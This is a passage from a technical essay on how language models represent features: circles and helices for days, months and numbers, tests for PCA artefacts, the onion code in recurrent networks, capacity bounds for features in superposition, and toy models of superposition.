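where f is a point in the plane, ε is 0.1, and the maximum is over all vectors v and constants c. This is the largest share of points that fits into one thin band across the plane. If the plane holds two equally common features that never occur together, a band along one axis contains at least half of the points. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best band holds only about 22%.

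An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Among 1,000 clusters from GPT-2, the clusters for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two. Engels and colleagues had already spotted these three by eye, so the ranking mainly shows that the test can detect known cases. When they combined the scores differently, the months fell to 105th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples, so we can't infer from their search how common such features are.

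The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, which makes the whole shape more like a cone. This fits Olah's criterion that a circular feature should shrink to a point as its activation weakens.

### Interventions on days and months

To find out whether models use the weekday and month circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, about as well as guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for calendar arithmetic.

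For the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the activations at the weekday token to points on a circle. They then moved the activation vector to another day's point and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. They also moved the vector to points in the plane away from any weekday, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day.

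They also tried the plane found by the autoencoder, which was trained without weekday labels. At layer 8, it worked slightly less well than the fitted plane, with an average effect of −2.01 on the difference between the two answers' scores, compared with −2.58. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still had an effect of −2.32, but the fitted plane had almost none. This makes it less likely that the circle appears only because they fitted one.

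Seven points on a circle, one for each day of the week, could still be seven separate features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah suggests checking for continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single feature. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday.

### Spirals for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more complicated shape for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They approximate the activation vector for a number a as

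h(a) = C [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a fitted matrix C. With one period this is an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 27 and 37 share a point because they end in the same digit, and the linear term tells them apart.

To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation vector for a wrong number with the fitted vector for the right one. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score at the best layer. It also shows the results of using the original activation vector, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial with as many terms as the helix in place of the fitted vector.

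| Task | Original vector | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a / 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix captures most of what the models need for addition and subtraction, but on three tasks it does worse than PCA, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

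Although the shape is curved, a linear probe can read each term in the formula. The computation is non-linear, because adding two angles u and v requires products: cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J copy both helices to the last token, and MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.

### Why a representation might curve

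Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as years on a timeline. They hypothesize that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. The directions then form a representation manifold, a curve or surface with the same topology as the feature. For example, the manifold is a curve with two ends for years and a loop for dates of the year.

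They also assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance D between them, as g(D²), where g decreases as D grows. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two directions is 2 − 2g(D²), which for small D is about −2g′(0)D². So each small step in the feature moves the representation along the curve by about √(−2g′(0)) times the size of the step. These steps add up, so length along the curve is proportional to distance in the feature, however much the curve bends. In GPT-2, the order of the years 1900 to 1999 along the curve had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with their true order.

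A curved representation is useful because it lets the next layer compute more functions of the feature with inner products. Let z run from 0 to 1 over the twentieth century. If the activations lie on a straight line, a threshold on an inner product can separate early years from late ones but can't pick out the 1950s. If the activations also contain z², a threshold can pick out the 1950s as the years when (z − 0.55)² is below about 0.0025, because (z − 0.55)² = z² − 1.1z + 0.3025 is a weighted sum of z² and z plus a constant.

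A shortage of dimensions can also affect the shape of a representation. In a small model from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the goal is to give each point on a circle a vector that is similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. In five, the best approximation has ripples, meaning that the similarity between two points becomes negative as they get further apart, then positive again.

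Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the curves to the training text. Suppose that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of months between them. In a 12 × 12 table of these values, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. Methods such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors, so month number t gets the coordinates

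(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 30° × t

The first pair forms the circle, and the others form ripples. Karkada and colleagues found this geometry in simple word vectors as well as in large language models. In word vectors of moderate dimension, it persisted even after they removed every sentence that names two months, because the use of many other words also depends on the season.

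*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including spherical symmetry. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, had found such a sphere in models with around 100 billion parameters. When they left out one celestial object at a time and predicted its position from the rest, R² was 65–85% for the better models, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. They also checked that the sphere wasn't a by-product of a flat map of the sky.

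### Curves that come from the analysis

PCA can produce waves from data that contain none. Suppose a layer represents each number a from 1 to 100 with 100 entries, where the first a entries are 1 and the rest are 0. As a increases, the projections onto the first three principal components follow half a cosine wave, a whole wave, and one and a half waves, respectively. Plotting the first projection against the second gives a parabola.

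*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes patterns known as phantom oscillations and cites work by Maxwell Shinn that traces them to noise, small shifts or smooth variation over time or space. Typically, each component has its own frequency, and lower-frequency components explain more of the variance. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording point out that methods like PCA optimise a statistical criterion, which may not lead to the most intuitive explanation.

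Karkada and colleagues derive the same pattern from word statistics. A rippled curve in a PCA plot is therefore good evidence that nearby values have similar vectors, but not that the model computes with waves. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 found for numbers are harder to explain this way, because they are short and match the decimal system. Kantamneni and Tegmark were more cautious about the period of 100.

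Researchers can check for artefacts in several ways:

- Fit the same shape to the values in random order. When Kantamneni and Tegmark did this, the helix no longer affected the answers.
- Plot single tokens. Researchers often apply PCA to the average vector for each value, but *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that the averages can lie near a line even if the individual tokens don't.
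- Look beyond two components. Modell and colleagues found that the circles for days and months in Mistral bend noticeably in the third.
- Count the attempts. Seven points placed around a circle at random are in the order of the week, in either direction, one time in 360. This can happen by luck if someone looks at many layers and planes. For twelve months the chance is about one in 20 million.
- Compare independent measures. *Context Is King* (2026) tested rings that a prompt imposes on a set of concepts. Across eight models, the score for how well the similarities matched a ring had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how clean the ring looked in PCA and 0.83 with how well the model answered questions about neighbours. The paper also used persistent homology, which detects loops without projecting the points onto a plane.

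An intervention remains the most direct test of whether the model uses the curve.

### Steering along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. They call this the model's belief about μ and σ.

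With σ fixed at 100, the activation vectors for means (μ) from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Linear classifiers could tell nine values of μ apart with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of values further away, so no single direction worked for the whole range.

They then tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average vectors for 700 and 300. The mean shifted as intended, but the standard deviation rose far above 100. When they followed a smooth curve through the average vectors for the values in between, the standard deviation stayed close to 100. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving along such curves also smoothly changes a model's descriptions of colours and temperatures.

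Sarfati and colleagues conclude that purely linear representations are often an inadequate abstraction. For steering with one fixed vector, their experiment supports this. But they steered in the last layer, where a normal distribution doesn't require a curve. The logarithm of its probability for the number y is

μy/σ² − y²/(2σ²) + a constant that doesn't depend on y

If σ is fixed, this changes linearly with μ. Normalisation aside, a model could store the distributions along a straight line, and the halfway point would have exactly the right mean and spread. Llama evidently doesn't store them this way, perhaps because of normalisation or because it only roughly estimates the probabilities of very unlikely numbers.

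The formula also affects how to interpret another of their results, that the activations for all combinations of μ and σ are not the sum of a curve for μ and a curve for σ. Even an ideal linear last layer would fail this test, because the quantities that add in that layer are μ/σ² and 1/σ². As with the black and white discs in Othello, it would be worth testing other features before concluding that the representation is not additive.

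### The onion code

Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a representation in which size matters more than direction (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat a random sequence of up to nine tokens from a set of 30. GRUs are networks that read one token at a time and keep a single state vector.

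The smallest networks learned a code that works like decimal notation. The number 3.72 is 3 × 1 + 7 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.01. We can't get the second digit by multiplying the number by a constant, because the result would have to rise by 1 when we add 0.1 to the number and stay the same when we add 1. But we can read off the 3, subtract it, and continue with 0.72. The small GRUs similarly add up the vectors of all the tokens, scaling them down more at each later position. The largest contribution determines the first output. The network receives this output as its next input and removes that token from its state, which leaves the next token's contribution as the largest.

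Csordás and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a separate linear subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. To test the onion hypothesis, they replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, scaled for that token's position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of the state vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
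|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The linear search failed in small networks that received their own outputs, but it found linear subspaces in equally small networks that solved the task without receiving them. This suggests that the failure was not a fault of the method. The onion intervention also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses.

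Neither linear probes nor MLP probes that predicted all positions at once could recover the sequence from the small networks. Only probes that removed the tokens one by one succeeded. Someone using only the usual probes would have concluded that the state vector no longer contained the sequence, even though the network was repeating it almost perfectly.

The onion code is linear under some definitions but not others. If the features are statements such as "token b is in third place", an ideal onion code satisfies f(x) = Az(x), since each feature adds a fixed vector. But the vectors for b in second and third place are parallel, so the features aren't linearly accessible. The code also violates Olah's criterion that scaling a feature's vector should change only the feature's strength, because lengthening the vector for "b in third place" turns it into the vector for "b in second place".

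### What is left of the strong hypothesis

Olah replies that the circles contradict only the claim that features are one-dimensional. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the inner product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 detects Tuesday without error. No inner product can recover the day's number from 0 to 6, because that number rises in equal steps around the circle and then drops back to 0. Engels and colleagues agree with Olah and call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

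Peng and colleagues argue that one-dimensional features can account for the circles. They picked out twelve features related to months from a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, and PCA on the activations of these twelve alone recovered the curved structure. The structure came from which features were active together, not from similarities between their directions. This shows that a description with one-dimensional features is possible, but it doesn't show that this description is the right one. For example, if the features for January and July never occur together, the theorem that makes atomic features unique doesn't apply to them. Describing the circle with two numbers is shorter and better matches how Mistral's answers depended on the angle.

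So the circles refute the strong hypothesis only if it requires one-dimensional features and "day of the week" counts as one feature. If the hypothesis allows features with several dimensions, the circles, helices and spheres are compatible with it, but the onion code is not, at least if linearity includes scaling. Lee and colleagues cite both the circles and the onion code as evidence that not all features have a linear representation. The small GRUs are a sufficient counterexample if the hypothesis covers all features in all neural networks.

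We can learn much less about language models from these results. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, and the onion code only allows a network to retrieve tokens in a fixed order. The results also don't refute Smith's version of the hypothesis, which is about the vast majority of features, because nobody has a representative sample of features from which to estimate the share of exceptions. In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith says that a mechanism that is hard to describe with linear directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, but that its defenders could save it by defining "feature" more vaguely. Counting a whole curve as one feature is such a change, and if we make it, we can no longer infer from the number of features how many directions a layer needs.

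## How many features can a layer hold if each must be linearly readable?

Suppose that every feature contributes one fixed vector times one number, so that f(x) = Az(x). We can then calculate how many features fit into a layer. The answer depends on the number of features m, the largest number k that are active at once, the number of dimensions d, and the error ε that we allow in each reading. Garg and colleagues look for the smallest d for which there are representation vectors aᵢ and probe vectors bᵢ with

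|⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every list of values z with at most k non-zero entries, all between −1 and 1. The same probes have to work for every such z, including the combination of features that causes the most interference.

### Compressed sensing

If the readout doesn't have to be linear, the answer comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. Here the d entries of the activation vector are the measurements and the m feature values are the signal. With more features than dimensions, many different z produce the same activation vector. A method called basis pursuit chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Candès, Tao, Donoho and others proved in 2006 that, for a suitable matrix A, this recovers every z with at most k non-zero entries exactly if d is of order

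k log(m/k),

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. A random matrix is usually suitable. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, proved that linear measurements can't do better than this order if the method must also give good approximations for signals that are only roughly sparse.

Basis pursuit is efficient because it solves for all features together. Suppose the vectors for "wolf" and "dog" overlap, so a text about dogs raises the reading for wolves. Basis pursuit can attribute the rise to the dog feature and set the wolf feature to zero. A linear probe for wolves can't do this, because it applies the same weights whether or not the dog feature is active.

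Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need more dimensions than compressed sensing. With m features, at most k of them active at once, and a fixed error, order k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes, and order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling k roughly doubles the required dimensions in compressed sensing but roughly quadruples them with linear probes. If only one feature is ever active, both methods need about log m dimensions.

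### Why k² log m dimensions are enough

The proof uses the same vectors for representing and reading the features, and it chooses them at random.

1. Set each of the d entries of each vector to 1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin. Every vector then has length 1.
2. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d random terms, each 1/d or −1/d, which mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its absolute value (the overlap) exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).
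3. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). If d = 4 ln(m)/μ², this is less than 1, so at least one choice of vectors keeps every overlap within μ.
4. The error in reading a feature is the sum of its overlaps with the other active features, each multiplied by a value between −1 and 1. This is at most kμ.

Setting μ = ε/k gives an error of at most ε with

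d = 4k² ln(m)/ε².

The square arises because k active features require overlaps k times smaller, and overlaps k times smaller require k² times as many dimensions.

Solving for m gives m = e^(ε²d/4k²), so for a fixed k and ε the number of features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a layer has room for a million features, a layer twice as wide has room for a million squared. This is the mathematical support for superposition, but it shows only that suitable vectors exist, not that training finds them or that a language model has that many features to store. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, so it can't read an exponential number of features one by one.

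### Why far fewer are not enough

The lower bound uses the m × m matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, the reading for feature i when only feature j is active. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because each vector has d entries.

Noga Alon proved that a matrix close to the identity can't have low rank. If an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and all other entries are smaller than η in absolute value, its rank is at least of order log(n)/(η² log(1/η)), for η between 1/√n and 1/2. Setting η to about ε/k gives the factor k²/log k.

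Applying the theorem to the whole matrix would give only one pair of features that interfere by more than ε/k, which isn't enough to break the error limit. Garg and colleagues instead apply it to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each group contains an interfering pair. These pairs can be represented as a graph, with a point for every feature and a line between any two that interfere. Since every group of r points contains a line, Turán's theorem implies that the graph has at least m²/2r − m/2 lines. Dividing by the m probes shows that some probe picks up interference of more than ε/k from at least m/2r − 1/2 = 2k other features.

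At least k of these 2k features push the reading in the same direction. If exactly k of those are active at full strength, and no other features are, their combined error exceeds k × ε/k = ε. So d can't have been that small.

### What the bounds allow

The representation vectors of different features are allowed to overlap, as those for "cat" and "happy" did. A simpler proof, showing only that a large enough set of vectors must include some that overlap strongly, therefore wouldn't establish the lower bound.

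In the earlier construction, aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*. If a\* and b\* are perpendicular to each other and to every cᵢ, then ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, so the probes work exactly as they would without the shared terms λa\* and λb\*. The strong correlation between feature vectors therefore takes up only two additional dimensions. Finding such a correlation in a model doesn't show that the layer is close to the limit on how many features it can hold.

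Adding a constant and an increasing activation function to the probes doesn't reduce the required number of dimensions much either. For features that are simply present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove that detecting each one still takes order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, as long as k is below √m. The ReLU removed the errors for three features in a plane, but it can't reduce k² to k in general because it acts on one reading at a time.

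### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Take a layer with d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000 random unit vectors, each serving as both representation and probe vector. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) gives the size of the largest overlap among all pairs as m and d grow:

2√(ln(m)/d) = 2√(13.8/4,096) ≈ 0.12

Any four active features can therefore add an error of at most about 0.46. If features are either 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 still detects all of them correctly. With five active features the limit is 0.58, so this argument no longer guarantees correct detection.

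The number of features matters much less than the number active at once. *how much superposition is there*, an online post, calculates each vector's largest overlap with any other and finds that the average is lower for 10 trillion random vectors in 8,192 dimensions than for 100,000 in 768. Doubling the number of features active at once has a much larger effect. With eight active features and the same error of 0.46, the formula guarantees room for only about 32 features in 4,096 dimensions, although using perpendicular vectors would make room for 4,096 without any error.

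The typical error is much smaller than the worst case of 0.46, which would require four features that each have the largest possible overlap with the same fifth feature, all with the same sign. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016, and their inner product is as likely to be negative as positive. Four such overlaps partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √4 × 0.016, or 0.03.

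### Most inputs instead of every input

*some costs of superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, had already argued that errors add up like a random walk, and estimated that up to d/(8 ln m) features can be active at once, which is 37 in this example. The post called its mathematics "very hand-wavey", and a commenter noted that it used the worst-case overlap where the typical one would have been right. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned the idea into a theorem. It considers random unit vectors and a set of k active features that doesn't depend on how the vectors turned out. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

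d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

This grows with k instead of k². We can see why by redoing the earlier proof, counting sets of active features instead of pairs. One factor of k comes from the variance of the sum of k random overlaps, which is k/d. The other comes from the number of ways to choose a probe and k active features, which is roughly m^(k+1) and has logarithm (k + 1) ln m. If the set of active features is fixed, only the m probes need to be counted, so the second factor disappears.

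For four active features in the example, the different guarantees give the following errors.

| Readings covered | Error |
|---|---|
| One reading, typical size | 0.03 |
| All million readings for one fixed set of features, with 99% probability | 0.19 |
| All readings for every set of four, counting sets | 0.37 |
| All readings for every set of four, from the largest overlap | 0.46 |

A reading with an error of 0.19 can distinguish the values 0, 0.5 and 1, but not ten different levels. If the reading only has to detect whether a feature is present, any error below 0.5 is small enough, and Vompa's formula allows 26 active features instead of the four guaranteed by the largest overlap.

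The theorem describes one fixed set of features and randomly drawn vectors, whereas a trained model has fixed vectors and many different inputs. To cover the second case, we lower the failure probability to 1 in 10,000, which raises the error only to 0.22. An average failure rate this low means that at least 99% of random choices of vectors work for at least 99% of all sets of four features.

But language models may not meet these conditions. The features in a text aren't a random selection, and training may give related features similar vectors, as Prieto and colleagues found for "December" and "Christmas" in small networks. If 25 active features each have a random overlap of about 0.016 with another feature, the errors in reading that feature typically add up to about 0.08. If the overlaps are each 0.05 and all have the same sign, the errors add up to 1.25. Vompa tested the theory in simulations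 with up to 4,096 features, and the predicted failure rates approached the observed ones when failures were rare. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

### The error measure matters too

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives another limit, which at first seems to contradict all this. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear readouts can explain at most d/m of their variance on average, or about 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Someone who judged the probes by R² would conclude that the features aren't linearly readable at all.

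Both results are right. If four of a million features are active on each input, any given feature is active on four inputs in a million, so always guessing "absent" has a mean squared error of 0.000004. The interference has a mean squared error of about 0.001, which is small compared with an active feature's value of 1 but about 240 times as large as the error from guessing. The linear readout with the highest R² therefore shrinks all its readings almost to zero. But applying a threshold of 0.5 to the original readings gets every feature right, whichever four are active.

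A low R² therefore doesn't rule out the kind of readability in the theorems, especially for rare features. A probe with a low average error may still read a few combinations of features badly, while the bounds by Garg and colleagues cover every combination.

### Decoders that work in several steps

A model could store features more densely than the linear bounds allow if its later layers decoded them in several steps. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out such iterative decoding. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reads each feature with one inner product and a simple non-linear step, so it might miss features stored this way.

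Vompa trained sparse autoencoders with different encoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B and measured how much the model's loss rose when their reconstructions replaced its activations. With the standard one-step encoder, the baseline, the loss rose by 0.100. It rose by only 0.041 with an encoder that picks out one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. Another iterative encoder, which corrects all the values together over 16 rounds, did worse than the baseline, with a rise of 0.132. On an image model, both iterative encoders beat the baseline.

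So the benefit depends on the algorithm as well as on having several steps. Vompa suggests that subtracting one feature at a time suits language models because a few of their features have very large values. Each autoencoder learned its own dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show whether Qwen's own features are too dense for linear probes.

### How close are real dictionaries to the limit?

The bounds so far concern the largest error. There is also a limit on the average interference, which researchers can compare with the vectors from a real model. Scale the probes so that each gives a reading of 1 for its own feature. The matrix of readings then has m ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most d. For any such matrix, the squares of all entries add up to at least m²/d. Subtracting the ones and averaging over the other entries gives a floor for the mean squared interference:

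(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

Three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane reach this floor. The formula gives 1/4, and every overlap is 1/2.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that random vectors come close to the floor, so a trained model's closeness to it doesn't imply that training found an efficient arrangement. The mean squared overlap of random vectors is 1/d, which for a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions is within half a percent of the floor. Borobia and colleagues compared random vectors with 40 published sets of vectors, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from MLP layers. In each case they used the best linear probes for those vectors and divided the mean squared interference by the floor.

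| Vectors | Ratio to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random, in numbers and dimensions matching the published sets | 1.0000–1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| Published sets from trained models | 1.0055–1.2018 |

Every published set had interference further above the minimum than its random counterpart. The largest gap was for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, where root-mean-square interference was only about 10% above the minimum, so on average these vectors are still nearly as easy to read as possible. The published and random sets differ more in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active at once before there is certain to be some feature that no linear classifier can read correctly on every combination of inputs. That number was between 13 and 45 for the published sets, 4 to 40 lower than for random vectors.

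The random-weights row comes from a control experiment on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In all ten layers tested, autoencoders trained on the real model were further from the floor than autoencoders trained the same way on a copy with random weights. Training an autoencoder is therefore not enough to produce the larger ratios, which seem to reflect something the language model learned. However, this evidence comes from a single pair of models, and features the autoencoder never uses can affect the ratio because the calculation includes all its vectors.

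What the ratio measures is how evenly the features share the available dimensions. Each feature has a leverage

hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ,

and the leverages add up to d. With the best probe, the squared interference from all other features adds up to 1/hᵢ − 1. The average reaches the floor exactly when every feature has the same leverage, d/m.

Features with equal leverage aren't necessarily distinguishable. Four features with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a leverage of 1/2, so the set reaches the floor exactly. But the first and third features have the same vector, so no decoder can tell which of them is active. Being close to the floor therefore doesn't show that a model has learned an efficient code, or even that its features are readable.

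Training does not always reach the floor either. When Borobia and colleagues trained small networks to minimise squared errors, the ratio ended between about 19 and 32, but when they used the fourth power of the errors instead, it stayed below 1.001.

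## What do toy models show about storing and computing more features than neurons?

Researchers can't easily check whether a large language model learns arrangements like those behind the capacity bounds, because nobody has a list of its features. They therefore use toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose features the researchers chose.

### The 2022 model

Most later work builds on the toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Its input x is a list of m feature values. The network compresses the list into d numbers and then tries to restore it:

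h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the representation vector of feature i. Because the network decodes with the transpose of the same matrix, wᵢ is also the feature's probe vector. For a single feature, the equation becomes

outputᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum is the interference from the other features.

Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ, which determines how much an error in that feature costs. Training minimises

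L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − outputᵢ)²

over many random inputs. The first step, h = Wx, is the equation for linear representation, so the experiment can't show that networks represent features linearly. It shows how training arranges the features in a network that does.

A version without the ReLU keeps the d most important features and drops the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with five features in two dimensions. If the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At a sparsity of 80%, it keeps four features in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their vectors form a pentagon.

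In an opposite pair, as in the earlier triangle, the ReLU sets an absent feature's negative reading to zero, so an error occurs only when both features are active. In a pentagon, neighbouring vectors of length 1 also produce a positive reading of 0.31 for each other. The network cancels most of this with a negative b and lengthens the vectors to compensate.

In a larger example with 20 features and five dimensions, each feature was 30% less important than the one before. As sparsity rose, the less important features began sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last.

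### Why the changes are sudden

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importance be 1 for the first feature and I for the second, with I at most 1. We can compare two arrangements:

- W = (1, 0) stores only the first feature. The best guess for the second is its average, p/2, which gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4).
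- W = (1, −1) stores both as an opposite pair. With b = 0, the output is exact unless both features are active. In that case each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of this error averages 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

The opposite pair is better if

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, sharing is better when each is active less than 4/7 (about 57%) of the time. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, the threshold drops to 16%. For rare features, the loss from dropping one falls in proportion to p, the probability that a feature is active, while the loss from sharing falls with p², because two rare features are seldom active together.

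When p crosses the threshold, the better arrangement changes abruptly from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, and found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, having it share the dimension, and giving it a dimension of its own.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how features share dimensions in a larger network, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured each feature's share of a dimension as

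Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. For three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees, this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. As they varied the sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
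| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Over a wide range of sparsities, the average stayed at one half because most features formed opposite pairs. Different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. During training, features jumped from one fraction to another, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time.

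These shapes depend on all features being alike. In a pentagon of five features, making one feature rarer draws the others towards it. If it becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Networks with two dimensions were so hard to train that Elhage and colleagues fitted each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The published shapes are therefore close to the best solutions, and a single training run may not reach them. They also thought there was a good chance that the geometry was partly specific to their model.

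### When features occur together

The features in this model are independent, unlike those of real text, but Elhage and colleagues also tried some simple correlations. Features that always occurred together had perpendicular vectors if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. When these features were active too often even for that, the network stored only their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

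In March 2026, Prieto and colleagues took the correlations from real text. They say a set of features is in superposition if every feature has a non-zero inner product with at least one other and some decoder can recover each feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε. A linear decoder is enough for linear superposition but not for non-linear superposition.

Linear superposition is possible because correlated features carry information about one another. Suppose the feature values always lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the layer, and the network projects onto that subspace. Apart from a constant, the interference in reading feature i is then

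(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

so it supplies exactly what the feature's own vector leaves out, as in the earlier example with adults, children and people.

A projection also needs smaller weights. To filter out interference with a ReLU, the feature vectors must have a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. In a projection, the squared lengths add up to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with the ReLU and 200 with the projection. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, therefore favours the projection.

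Prieto and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with twelve features arranged like the months, so that neighbours tended to occur together. When the layer had fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network placed all twelve features on a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

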